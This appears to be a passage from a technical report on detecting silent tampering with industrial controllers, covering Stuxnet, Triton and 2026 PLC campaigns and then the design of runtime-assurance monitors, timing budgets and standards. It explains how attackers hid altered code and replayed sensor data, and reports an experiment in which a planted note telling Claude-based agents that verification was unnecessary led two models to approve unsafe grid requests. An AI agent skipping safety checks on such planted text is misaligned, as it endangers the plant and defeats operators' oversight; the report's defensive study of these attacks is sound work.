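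In both accounts, the PLC's own program stopped during the sabotage. This makes the attack less silent than a changed gain, because an AUTOSAR-style watchdog would have detected that the program no longer reached its marked points, provided that Stuxnet did not interfere with the watchdog. Langner thinks that experienced engineers would eventually have found the stoppage with ordinary diagnostic tools if they had had reason to suspect the rotor speeds. He adds that staff could have taken off their protective headsets and heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again, a sound that Stuxnet could not falsify.

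Checking the stored program would have failed as well, at least by the usual route. Engineers read and write a Siemens PLC with software on a Windows computer, and Stuxnet replaced the library file through which that software reaches the PLC. Symantec lists what the false library did:

- When an engineer asked for an infected block of the program, it removed the malicious code and returned a clean copy.
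- When an engineer listed the blocks on the PLC, it left out Stuxnet's own.
- When an engineer wrote a new version of the main program, it infected that version on the way.

A hash taken through this library would have matched the approved program even while the PLC ran something else. Reloading the approved program, the obvious remedy, would have reinstalled the infection. However, only the library on the Windows computer hid the altered code, so an engineer who read the PLC from an uninfected computer would probably have seen it.

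### A false calibration

An earlier version of Stuxnet attacked the gas pressure in Natanz's centrifuges instead of their speed, and came closer to changing only parameters. The centrifuges broke so often that the plant had a protection system to work around the failures. This system isolated a failing centrifuge by closing valves, and if the pressure in the remaining ones rose above a setpoint, a pressure controller opened an exhaust valve.

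The attack closed valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out. The exhaust valves then had to stay shut while the pressure rose. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers kept them shut by overwriting the calibration of the pressure sensors, which is the set of stored numbers used to convert a sensor's electrical signal into a pressure. With false numbers, the controller would have converted every signal to a normal pressure and never opened the exhaust valves.

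The pressure controller then responded correctly to the pressure it read, and a reference copy given the same reading would also have kept the valve shut. Similarly, in the running example, if a false calibration reduces the measured deviation to a fifth of its true value, a controller with the intended gain of 1 issues the same commands as a correctly calibrated one with a gain of 0.2. A reference copy placed after the calibration issues those commands too. An attacker can alter a neural network's input normalisation in the same way, so a reference copy should receive raw sensor signals and apply its own trusted calibration.

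The attack also hid itself from the main PLC by recording the incoming sensor signals for 21 seconds and replaying them in a loop to the plant's program and the operators' screens. The program kept running on the false inputs, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The theorem on falsified measurements implies that a monitor receiving only the replayed signals could not have determined the true pressure.

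It might still have detected the loop. According to Symantec, the recording held 21 readings taken a second apart and the attack phase lasted seven minutes, so the same 21 values would have repeated about 20 times. Real sensor noise rarely repeats exactly, whereas comparing each reading with the one 21 seconds earlier would have found a perfect match every time. The test is weaker for a sensor so coarse that a steady pressure always gives the same number, and an attacker could defeat it by adding fresh noise to the recording.

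### Failures that looked ordinary

The centrifuges often broke even without an attack, so extra breakages were less likely to reveal one. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, who put the failure rate at up to 10% a year.

The formula for detection delay can be used to estimate roughly how long this background of ordinary failures could hide an attack. One PLC in the protection system served up to six groups of 164 centrifuges, or 984 centrifuges. At 10% a year, about eight of these would fail in an ordinary month. Suppose an attack raised the failure rate by half, and the operator accepted one false alarm in ten years. If failures occur independently, the best possible test would need about five months to detect the increase using data from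 all six groups, and nearly three years using data from only one. If the rate doubled, the test would detect it using data from all six groups in about a month and a half.

Even then, the operator would know only that more centrifuges were breaking. Langner argues that the attackers intended this. The pressure attack monitored the centrifuges, most likely through their vibration sensors, and stopped before causing a catastrophe. Destroying hundreds at once would have prompted an investigation that found the cause fairly easily, whereas extra stress would wear rotors out early and leave engineers looking for a fault in the machines.

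How much damage Stuxnet did remains unclear. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that a major problem in one part of the plant directly affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. Langner points out that no public information exists on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the 2009 problems could in theory have had another cause.

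### How Stuxnet came to light

Antivirus researchers discovered Stuxnet because of how it spread between Windows computers, not because of its effects on the centrifuges or their controllers. To reach the plant, later versions copied themselves from one computer to another using previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates. This made them conspicuous, and in June 2010 a small Belarusian company, VirusBlokAda, reported the malware.

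The earliest Stuxnet sample Symantec had seen had a compilation time of 22 June 2009, 360 days before VirusBlokAda's report. Another 50 days passed before Symantec reported that Stuxnet could alter and hide code on PLCs. These figures measure how long the malware went unrecognised. Nobody has published the date on which Stuxnet first altered a drive's speed, so the delay between that change and its discovery is unknown.

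The pressure attack stayed hidden longer. According to Langner, an unidentified person submitted a sample to VirusTotal, a shared antivirus service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. It looked much like an ordinary Siemens controller project file, and its only oddity was a missing copyright notice. Langner doubts that anyone would have found it without the later, more noticeable version, which still contained the pressure attack's code but no longer used it.

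### Triton and the redundant processors

A safety controller monitors a process for dangerous conditions and shuts it down if one occurs. Its parameters are mostly trip limits. If someone raised a limit, the controller's commands would still match those of a reference copy running on live data until the process reached the original limit.

In 2017, attackers used malware now called Triton against Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, at a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to the security firm FireEye, quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017), the attackers gained remote access to an engineering workstation and used it to reprogram the controllers. A Triconex controller runs its program on redundant processing units. In some of the controllers, the application code on these units failed a validation check, so those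 controllers went into a safe failure state and shut the plant down. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) also attributes the shutdown to failed code validation.

This resembled a parameter-side check, since the controllers examined stored code rather than behaviour. It needed no reference digest, because the units could serve as references for one another. Such a comparison works well for accidental faults. If a stray particle flips a bit in one unit's memory, the others stay unchanged and the next check reveals the mismatch. The comparison gives much less protection against deliberate changes, because if an attacker writes the same altered code to every unit, the copies still match. A change sent through the normal programming route would ordinarily reach all the units.

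The attackers seem to have exposed themselves by accident. A news article reposted by InfoSec News attributes this to a flaw in the malware's code. Kling, who spoke for Schneider Electric in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, thinks they probably did not intend a shutdown, and adds, "Had the plant not tripped, it's likely the malware would have gone unnoticed."

The plant first tripped in June 2017, and its owners blamed a mechanical glitch. They called in investigators only after more safety systems tripped in August (on the 4th, according to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*). The inquiry that found the malware began about two months after the first trip, and the attackers must have been inside the plant's network for some time before June. FireEye published its report in December.

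### Altered safety limits in the United States

Attackers in a 2026 campaign made changes that would be even harder to see in a controller's outputs. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with six other agencies and updated in July, describes attacks on PLCs exposed to the internet. The attackers connected with the manufacturers' own programming software and copied the project files, which contain a PLC's logic and configuration settings.

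At one American site, they then installed an altered project file. It retained the logic that downstream equipment needed, so the PLC kept working, but added logic that overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The FBI and CISA also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, and manipulation of the data on operators' displays. Systems could then enter an unsafe condition without warning.

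This is a dormant change in a working plant. The altered PLC presumably sends the same commands as the original until the process crosses a safe limit. Then no alarm sounds, and the operator can't use the emergency shutdown because the attacker has disabled it.

The agencies therefore advise operators to check the stored program by using the manufacturers' integrity tools and comparing the running program with a known good version. For Rockwell Automation's PLCs, they single out reusable modules called Add-On Instructions. A program may call one module in many places, so an attacker who alters the module affects every call without changing the lines that call it.

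Two of the recommendations follow from how long a change can go unnoticed. Operators should inspect a backup for malicious logic before restoring it. If a plant keeps backups for 90 days and a change has been in place for a year, every backup contains the change. Operators should also validate the program before turning a PLC's physical switch to "run", because that position blocks remote changes, which strongly protects an intact program but also keeps an altered one in place.

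The FBI does not say how long it took to detect the altered safety limits, but it does give some idea of how long a known change can persist. In an earlier campaign, which began in November 2023, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 devices and replaced their valid logic with malicious code. More than two years later, the FBI reported that this code "continues to be observed to date". It is not clear whether the code remained on the original devices or appeared on new ones.

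### Comparing controllers across sites

The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency report in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that intruders changed the network addresses and passwords of water utilities' programmable logic controllers, which locked the utilities out. Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents between 27 July 2026 and the public warning on 30 July. Most of the attacks were obvious because the altered settings caused a loss of availability, which operators notice at once.

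At least one organisation also found altered project files after noticing that the logic differed between several of its sites. Comparing sites is the redundant-processor check on a larger scale. An operator with ten similar pumping stations can compare their programs without a trusted original and investigate a station that differs from the other nine.

As in Triton, comparing sites cannot reveal an attack that alters every site in the same way. Such an attack is a realistic worry, because the FBI also found that several victims had similar networks set up by third parties, which may let an intruder repeat a successful attack on other victims. Comparison between sites is also better at finding altered logic than altered parameters. Ten stations may run the same program, but their tanks differ in size and their pumps in power, so their setpoints and gains differ legitimately. A gain of 0.2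 at one station and 1 at another may both be correct. Operators of drones or inverters that share a single set of neural network weights would find comparison easier, because every unit should give the same digest.

### What the Siemens advisory reports

In August 2026, American agencies warned of another threat, this time to Siemens PLCs. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to write their tools. These scripts combine a public software library with code that imitates legitimate monitoring programs, and can read and write a PLC's memory, configuration data and logic. The targets include models in the S7-1500 series that serve as safety controllers.

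The advisory contains no reports of altered logic, altered setpoints or effects on a plant. But the attackers did read and write data blocks, the areas of memory where a Siemens program keeps its values, which can include setpoints. NSA does not specify what they wrote. It lists reconnaissance, tool testing and preparation for later attacks as possible purposes, and judges that the activity as a whole is probably meant to build the ability to disrupt plants.

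A test write and a sabotaged setpoint can look alike in a network log. The advice to operators is therefore to check the context, looking for writes outside scheduled maintenance periods, connections from computers that engineers don't use, and configuration changes without a matching work order. Checking work orders is the most useful of these against a careful intruder, because a new value may be plausible even when no engineer can account for it. If an AI agent retunes the controller, a trusted record of its authorised updates would have to replace the work orders.

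### Which changes become public

None of these published accounts credits a monitor of commands or plant behaviour with finding the change:

| Case | What revealed it | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, altered drive speeds | Malware on Windows computers | About a year from the earliest known sample |
| Triton | Failed comparison of code between redundant processors | About two months from the first shutdown to the investigation |
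| Overridden safety limits, 2026 | Analysis of the project file | Not published |
| Altered files at a water utility, 2026 | Differences in logic between sites | Not published |

Four cases are too few to rank the methods. Few plants may have had a monitor that compared commands with an independent copy of the program, so that method may have had little chance to detect anything. The cases do show that ordinary operator screens are poor evidence of a controller's condition, because attackers falsified or froze the readings in at least two of the cases.

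Published cases are also a biased sample, because a change that nobody finds is never reported. If operators discovered every lockout but only one silent change in twenty, the reports would undercount silent changes by a factor of about twenty. The true proportion discovered can't be worked out from the reports, so incident counts can't show how common silent changes are. Nor can they be used to estimate a typical detection delay, because the longest delays belong to changes that nobody has found yet.

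*Fast16* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security firm SentinelOne uncovered sabotage malware used in 2005. The malware altered the results of high-precision calculation software and spread from one system to another. The public learned of it about 21 years later, though its victims may have detected it much sooner and kept quiet.

Fast16 altered calculations rather than a running controller, but a controller can depend on such calculations. If an engineer uses tampered software to calculate a gain or a safety limit, the value is already wrong when someone signs it, as with a gain calculated from poisoned data. Repeating the calculation on a second computer would not expose the error if the malware had spread there too.

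### From PLCs to learned systems

The PLCs in these cases ran logic that people had written, which made the altered programs easier to interpret. An engineer who compares two versions of such a program can see that a new line overrides a pressure limit. With neural network weights, a hash reliably shows that two files differ, but an engineer can't tell from the changed numbers which behaviour the attacker wanted. The operator of a learned controller would have to test for it, and testing can miss a dormant change.

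Commercial language models provide some field experience with learned systems, though not with control. In May 2025, xAI reported an unauthorised change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. In September, Anthropic described faults that had degraded the answers of its model Claude while the service stayed up. Availability checks would have passed during these faults, as they would for a controller with a wrong gain. Users complain when a chatbot's answers are bad or strange, but nobody reads the commands that a controller sends to a valve 100 times a second. How quickly users notice a faulty chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how soon an operator would notice a faulty controller.

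## Designing a monitor for safety-critical control

Nobody reads a controller's commands as they go out, so the operator has to decide in advance how to detect a bad one and how to respond. Where failure is dangerous, operators usually use runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the plant and, when the plant comes too close to danger, switches control from the untrusted controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified.

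### How runtime assurance works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the Simplex architecture, the classic form of run time assurance. It consists of an untrusted controller, a fallback controller, a monitor and a switch. The untrusted controller can be a neural network or a human pilot, because the other parts don't depend on how it works.

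The monitor's safe region should contain only states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop, so at this speed the safe region ends 25 metres from the wall. At 10 metres, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but it will crash whichever controller is driving.

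Each control cycle then runs as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the plant would reach under that command.
3. If the predicted state is inside the safe region, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the switch sends the fallback's command to the actuator.
5. The fallback stays in charge until a release condition holds, and then the untrusted controller resumes.

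The monitor keeps the plant safe because the fallback can hold the plant inside the region from any state in it. The monitor passes a command only if the command leads to another state in the region, so the fallback can still take over at the next step and at every step after that. This guarantee requires accurate measurements and a good model of the plant, but no assumptions about the untrusted controller.

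Engineers can calculate the safe region in advance, which makes the check fast, but the calculation becomes intractable for complicated plants and the result is usually smaller than the true region. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state in every cycle and accept the command only if the simulated plant avoids danger and ends in a state already known to be safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) divides the work between design time and operation. Its check took 0.0281 milliseconds on average in a 50-millisecond control period, but the worst case, which a safety design has to allow for, was 4.13 milliseconds.

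The release condition is especially important when someone has altered the parameters. In what Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design, the untrusted controller resumes as soon as the plant is back inside the safe region. If the controller's gain is still wrong, it may repeatedly drive the plant to the boundary, making control switch back and forth. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition holds. For a suspected parameter change, that condition should include a check of the stored parameters.

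### Limiting harm without finding the cause

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system acted only on the predicted flight path, so it did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

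Runtime assurance responds to a wrong gain in the same way whether the cause is a flipped bit, an intruder or a corrupted AI agent. It also covers a gain that was already wrong when an engineer signed it, and a dormant change once its trigger occurs.

However, the monitor doesn't react to anything that happens inside the safe region. Suppose harm in the running example starts at a deviation of 10 and engineers set the switch to act at about 7. At 50 samples per second, with noise of standard deviation 1, the healthy loop crosses that limit about once a year. With K = 0.2, the plant swings about twice as widely and crosses the limit after about 20 seconds on average. With K = 0.9, it crosses about four times a year, so the operator would hardly notice a difference.

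That may be acceptable for safety but not for other concerns such as energy use and wear. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap for vehicles. Existing filters mainly prevent collisions and other immediate dangers, but a command that passes them can still leave the vehicle unable to reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

### Where runtime assurance fails

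Some plants have no safe fallback. A car can stop and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, but a chemical reactor may keep heating up after its controller stops. Hobbs and colleagues describe a partial remedy for cases where engineers can't guarantee that the fallback will always find a safe path. The system stores the last path that a simulation showed to be safe and follows it if the fallback can't find a new one, but that path must still end in a safe state.

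A fallback that works from one state may fail from another. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) therefore requires engineers to verify, before operation, that the fallback is safe in every state where a switch could occur. At each sample, the monitor calculates how long the current controller's safety proof will remain valid. It switches to the fallback when the remaining time is no longer than one sampling interval. The guarantee assumes that switching is instantaneous.

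Real switches take time, and the plant keeps moving during the delay. If the car's monitor and switch together take half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before it brakes, so the monitor has to act at 35 metres from the wall instead of 25. Al-Eryani states the general condition that however far the plant can move during the whole delay, the fallback must still be able to recover. The delay includes the time needed to estimate the plant's state. A monitor that reconstructs the state from the last ten samples gets the state from nine samples ago. At 50 samples per second, that is a delay of 0.18 seconds, during which the car travels 3.6 metres.

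A monitor can't count on the plant returning to the recoverable region once it has left. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) optimises the time of the switch and excludes any time after the plant has left this region, even if the plant would later re-enter it.

Early switches annoy operators, so designers also have a reason to switch late. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A system that waits this long has little room for any delay its designers left out of their calculations.

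### A timing budget for the running example

Suppose harm follows 2 seconds after the gain changes to K = 0.2, and the loop runs at 50 samples per second. The operator accepts one false alarm a year, or one in about 1.6 billion samples. By the delay formula, a statistical test of the plant's response needs about 50 samples, or 1 second, to detect the change. That leaves 1 second to switch to the fallback and bring the plant under control.

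But the 1-second delay is only an average, since the evidence depends on how far noise pushes the plant. By a rough calculation, the delay exceeds 2 seconds in about one case in seven. The operator would have to allow nearly 4 seconds to be 99% sure of an alarm. Monitoring the plant's response alone is therefore not enough to protect this loop.

| Check | Average time to alarm, K = 0.2 | Average time to alarm, K = 0.9 |
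|---|---|---|
| Reference copy compared with exact digital commands | 0.02 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Statistical test of the plant's response | 1 second | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Limit on the deviation, set at about 7 | 20 seconds | 3 months |
| Hash of the parameters every 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hash of the parameters at every sample | 0.02 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

The figures for the statistical test assume that its designer chose the right change to test for in each case. The hash check doesn't depend on that choice, but running it once every 10 seconds is too slow here. If switching and recovery take 1 second, the check has to detect the change within the first second, and it has a one in ten chance of doing so.

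For a small controller, hashing the parameters more often detects changes sooner and takes little processor time. The small computer in Das and colleagues' PLC prototype could hash the drone network's parameters 50 times a second using less than 0.1% of its processor time. That would leave almost the full 2 seconds for switching and recovery. A large vision model would take much longer to hash, so its operator would have to rely more on a reference copy, or check the weights in portions as the processor fetches them.

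The allowance for false alarms also has to cover the whole plant. If each loop has one false alarm a year, a plant with 100 loops has about two a week. Dividing the allowance among the 100 loops adds only about 11 samples to the average delay for K = 0.2.

### What each check catches

The table below applies the four kinds of check to five kinds of change. It assumes that the monitor works correctly and, except in the last row, that the measurements have not been falsified.

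| Change | Availability check | Output-only check | Parameter-side check | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, such as K = 0.2 | Misses it | Reference copy: at the first sample off the setpoint. Plant's response: after about 1 second | At the next hash | When the plant nears its limit, here after about 20 seconds |
| Small, such as K = 0.9 | Misses it | Reference copy: once the difference exceeds its tolerance. Plant's response: after minutes | At the next hash | Hardly ever reacts |
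| Dormant | Misses it | Reference copy: at the first trigger. Test queries: probably never | At the next hash | After the trigger, if the plant nears its limit |
| Wrong when signed | Misses it | A copy of the same file misses it. A test against the intended response can catch it | A hash misses it. A test of the gain's effect on the loop may catch it | When the plant nears its limit |
| K = 0.2 with falsified measurements | Misses it | May miss it | At the next hash | May react too late or not at all |

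Parameter-side checks and runtime assurance each catch problems that the other can miss. Hashing the parameters frequently catches every change made after signing, including changes an attacker hides with false measurements. Runtime assurance guards against parameters that were already wrong when they were signed, as long as its measurements have not been falsified.

If the parameters were wrong when signed and an attacker also falsifies the measurements, all four checks can miss the error. The hash matches, a reference copy loaded from the same file agrees with the controller, and runtime assurance receives readings that make the plant seem safe. Only measurements that the attacker cannot falsify can then reveal the danger.

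### Independent measurements and copies

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested how much such measurements help, using a simulated electricity network with 26 solar installations. A safety gate decided on requests to let solar panels export more power, which raises the voltage. The gate predicted the new voltage from the same data that the requester used. When an attacker falsified the installations' reports, the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, although it also ran standard tests for bad data.

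Asking the same installations for their readings again hardly helped. The gate still approved 94% of the unsafe requests because the attacker repeated the same false answers. An independent gate took readings from up to four customers' electricity meters, which the attacker didn't control. It added the predicted rise to each metered voltage and approved the request only if no total exceeded the limit. When a small trial of the change was also run before approval, this gate let through 3.1% of the unsafe requests.

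The independent gate also rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the original, but the test was deliberately hard. Every safe request would have brought the voltage within 1% of its limit.

How the monitor uses the independent readings also matters. Xia tried adding the same four readings to the network's overall estimate, which combined them with many false ones. At similar rates of false rejection, the monitor approved 32% of the unsafe requests with this method, compared with 8% when it used the readings to check the voltage directly. A designer should therefore let a trusted measurement override the suspect ones instead of averaging it with them.

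Xia then let the attacker adapt to the independent gate, which used independent voltages but still took the starting output from the false reports. The attacker reported that the solar installations were already producing close to their maximum, so the gate predicted only a small rise in voltage and approved 87% of the unsafe requests. After Xia replaced the reported output with limits set by the operator, an attack adapted to the new gate succeeded in 20% of cases. An independent sensor therefore isn't enough if any other input to the calculation comes from the suspect channel.

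Errors in shared records let unsafe requests through even without an attacker. When the network's records put a solar installation on the wrong one of three electrical phases, the original gate approved 42% of the unsafe requests. The independent gate approved 12%, partly because the meters carried the same wrong labels. In another test, an inverter's voltage-control function was off while the records listed it as on, which is a silent change to an ordinary setting. There, the original gate approved 12% of the unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 3%.

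The monitor's reference copy should likewise come from protected storage that the controller can't write to, and it should receive raw signals. Running it on separate hardware also prevents one failure from disabling both it and the controller. Separate development teams offer less protection than one might hope, since experiments that Xia cites found that independently written versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

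The monitor and fallback have parameters too. If someone changes the braking strength stored in the car's monitor from 8 to 16, the monitor will not intervene until the car is 12.5 metres from the wall, half the distance it needs to stop. These parameters therefore need the same hashing and protected storage as the controller's. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained to choose the controller best suited to current conditions. This improved safety and performance in two driving simulations, but it also gives the operator a second set of learned parameters to protect.

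Signing the measurements doesn't guarantee that they describe the plant. Al-Eryani gives the example of a phone that deliberately creates a poor radio connection and then reports it truthfully. The report passes every cryptographic check because it isn't forged. Similarly, a person can mislead a heating controller by warming its thermometer by hand.

### Authorised updates and changing plants

An authorised update changes the parameters just as an attack does, so the operator needs a way to register it with the monitor. A safe method is to load the new parameters into the monitor's reference copy before installing them, and run that copy on live inputs without connecting it to the actuator. Engineers can then compare its commands with those of the old controller under real conditions. Disabling the monitor during installation is less safe because it gives an intruder an opportunity to act.

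Once an update is approved, the controller and the monitor should adopt the new parameters and the new digest at the same sample. If the controller changes one second earlier, it will issue 50 samples of commands that don't match the monitor's parameters. A controller with memory also needs its stored state adjusted for the new parameters, because an accumulated error calculated for one gain can make the command jump with another. The old parameters should remain available in case the new ones perform badly, but only authorised staff should be able to restore them.

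Engineers needn't repeat the safety argument for runtime assurance after every retraining, because the argument doesn't involve the untrusted controller. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main advantages of runtime assurance. Engineers may need to revise the argument when the plant changes, because the safe region depends on the plant's dynamics.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel et al., 2026) describes experiments with a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten obstacles. A "shield" corrected any command that would bring the vehicle closer to an obstacle than its braking distance. The researchers varied the vehicle's mass and its braking and accelerating forces. When the shield still used the old values, the vehicle crashed, mainly when it was heavy or its brakes were weak. Updating the shield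 eliminated the collisions throughout the tested range, without retraining the neural network that steered the vehicle.

The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak, since the vehicle needed more room to stop. But Stolz and colleagues found that it also intervened more often when the vehicle was lighter or the engine was stronger, even though the vehicle reached its goal at least as often as before. A rise in interventions is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show on its own that the controller has gone wrong, so the operator should also judge the controller by how well it performs its task.

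### Controllers that adapt

Runtime assurance suits a controller that keeps learning, because runtime assurance doesn't need a record of the correct parameters. But learning can make a fault harder to diagnose, because the parameters may move far from their starting values whether the controller has adapted to a worn valve or learned from poisoned data. Saving trusted versions of the controller at intervals lets the operator restore an earlier one.

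When an AI agent sends a new gain every second, a check has to finish before the gain takes effect. Eslami and Yu's proposed tests of the stability margin and the worst transient gain could serve as this check, which the agent should not be able to skip. In Xia's experiments, agents based on three Claude models usually checked the meter readings without being told to. But after Xia planted a note stating that verification wasn't required, two of the three models approved some unsafe requests in full. An enforced gate outside the agent stopped all the violations the note had caused.

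Making a check mandatory doesn't prevent violations that its rules wrongly allow. When Xia gave two of the models the gate as an optional tool, they used it in at least 93% of cases. Requiring its use didn't reduce violations, because the remaining ones came from requests the gate had wrongly approved.

### What official documents ask for

Official documents cover altered software in more detail than altered control parameters. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, treats corrupted memory as a hardware fault that diagnostic tests should find. Its Part 2 lists suitable techniques, including checksums and duplicate blocks of memory, and rates how thoroughly each one detects faults. For a safety function in continuous use with no redundant channel, the test interval plus the reaction time must be shorter than the time in which a fault leads to harm, so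 a hash every 10 seconds would be far too slow for the running example's 2-second limit. The standard's memory tests mainly address random faults, however, and a checksum short enough to suit that purpose may not detect changes made by a deliberate attacker.

IEC 62443-3-3, a security standard for industrial control systems, calls for systems that can detect, record, report and prevent unauthorised changes to software and stored information (requirement SR 3.4). NIST SP 800-82, the American guide to operational technology security, includes a similar integrity control, SI-7, and advises operators to ensure that integrity-checking tools don't disturb the process. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends existing safety standards to AI components and covers both their development and their monitoring in operation.

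The mandatory rules for North America's power grid changed in 2026. Under the version now in force, CIP-010-4, utilities keep a record of approved configurations, called a baseline. They must check for changes to it at least every 35 days and investigate any unauthorised ones (MRO, *Initial Performance of Recurring CIP Standard Requirements*). After an authorised change, they have 30 days to update the baseline (myctrl.tools, *CIP-010-4 1.3*).

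The American energy regulator, FERC, approved a replacement, CIP-010-5, in March 2026. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that a fixed baseline suits virtual machines poorly, because they no longer stay on particular servers. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to FERC, but utilities have at least two years to prepare. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives 1 July 2028 as the start date for the new standards, and utilities may adopt them earlier.

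NERC's *CIP-010-5* drops the general baseline and instead requires utilities to authorise changes that affect cybersecurity controls (Requirement R1, Part 1.1). For the most critical systems, utilities must still look for unauthorised changes every 35 days (Requirement R2, Part 2.1). The list of seven items to monitor includes network access, software and firmware, event logging, authentication and user accounts, but doesn't mention gains, setpoints or neural network weights. The rule for firmware updates would probably cover weights built into firmware, as on the drone, but probably not a gain written straight into a controller's memory.

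Utilities must monitor for these changes only "per system capability", so a utility could decide for itself that a closed device with few settings can't support the check, and choose another safeguard. FERC considered that too opaque and ordered NERC, the body that writes the standards, to set clear criteria and require utilities to report each use of the exception. Even without exceptions, a check every 35 days can't protect a control loop that leads to harm in 2 seconds, though it can limit how long an intruder's change goes unnoticed.

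The voluntary joint guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 comes closer to runtime assurance. It advises operators to maintain a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour (section 4.1), and to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI (section 3.4). It also calls for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control (section 2.4) and for procedures to bypass or replace a failed AI system (section 4.2). The guidance warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. CISA notes that existing AI standards mostly concern ordinary computer systems, not industrial ones.

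### Stopping or continuing after an alarm

An alarm doesn't always justify a shutdown. If a loop has a real silent change once in ten years and its monitor raises one false alarm a year, an operator who stops the plant at every alarm will have about ten needless shutdowns for each justified one. CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with real faults in this way before they rely on a system.

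The response can depend on the kind of alarm. After a hash mismatch, the fallback should take over at once unless someone has forgotten to register an update. A statistical alarm is less certain. If the fallback can run the plant almost as well as the learned controller, switching immediately causes little disruption, and staff can investigate while production continues. If the only fallback is a shutdown, the monitor might first compare the controller's commands with those of a reference copy, if this takes a fraction of a second. When harm may follow within 2 seconds, software has to make the decision because an operator can't react in time.

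Stopping can itself be dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a sudden stop on a motorway may cause a crash. The designers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first among their requirements and "do not interfere" second, ahead of preventing collisions. For example, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. An attacker could also trigger alarms to cause outages, which is another reason to prefer a fallback that keeps the plant running.

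Manual control is a realistic fallback only when the process is slow and staff still practise controlling it by hand. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, so a plant that lists manual control as its fallback should rehearse it.

Staff should save a copy of the altered parameters before reloading the approved ones, because reloading erases the best evidence of what happened. If an intruder still has access, or a memory chip is failing, the same change may return within minutes. The learned controller should therefore resume only after staff have explained the mismatch, and the monitor should keep checking more often than usual for some time afterwards.
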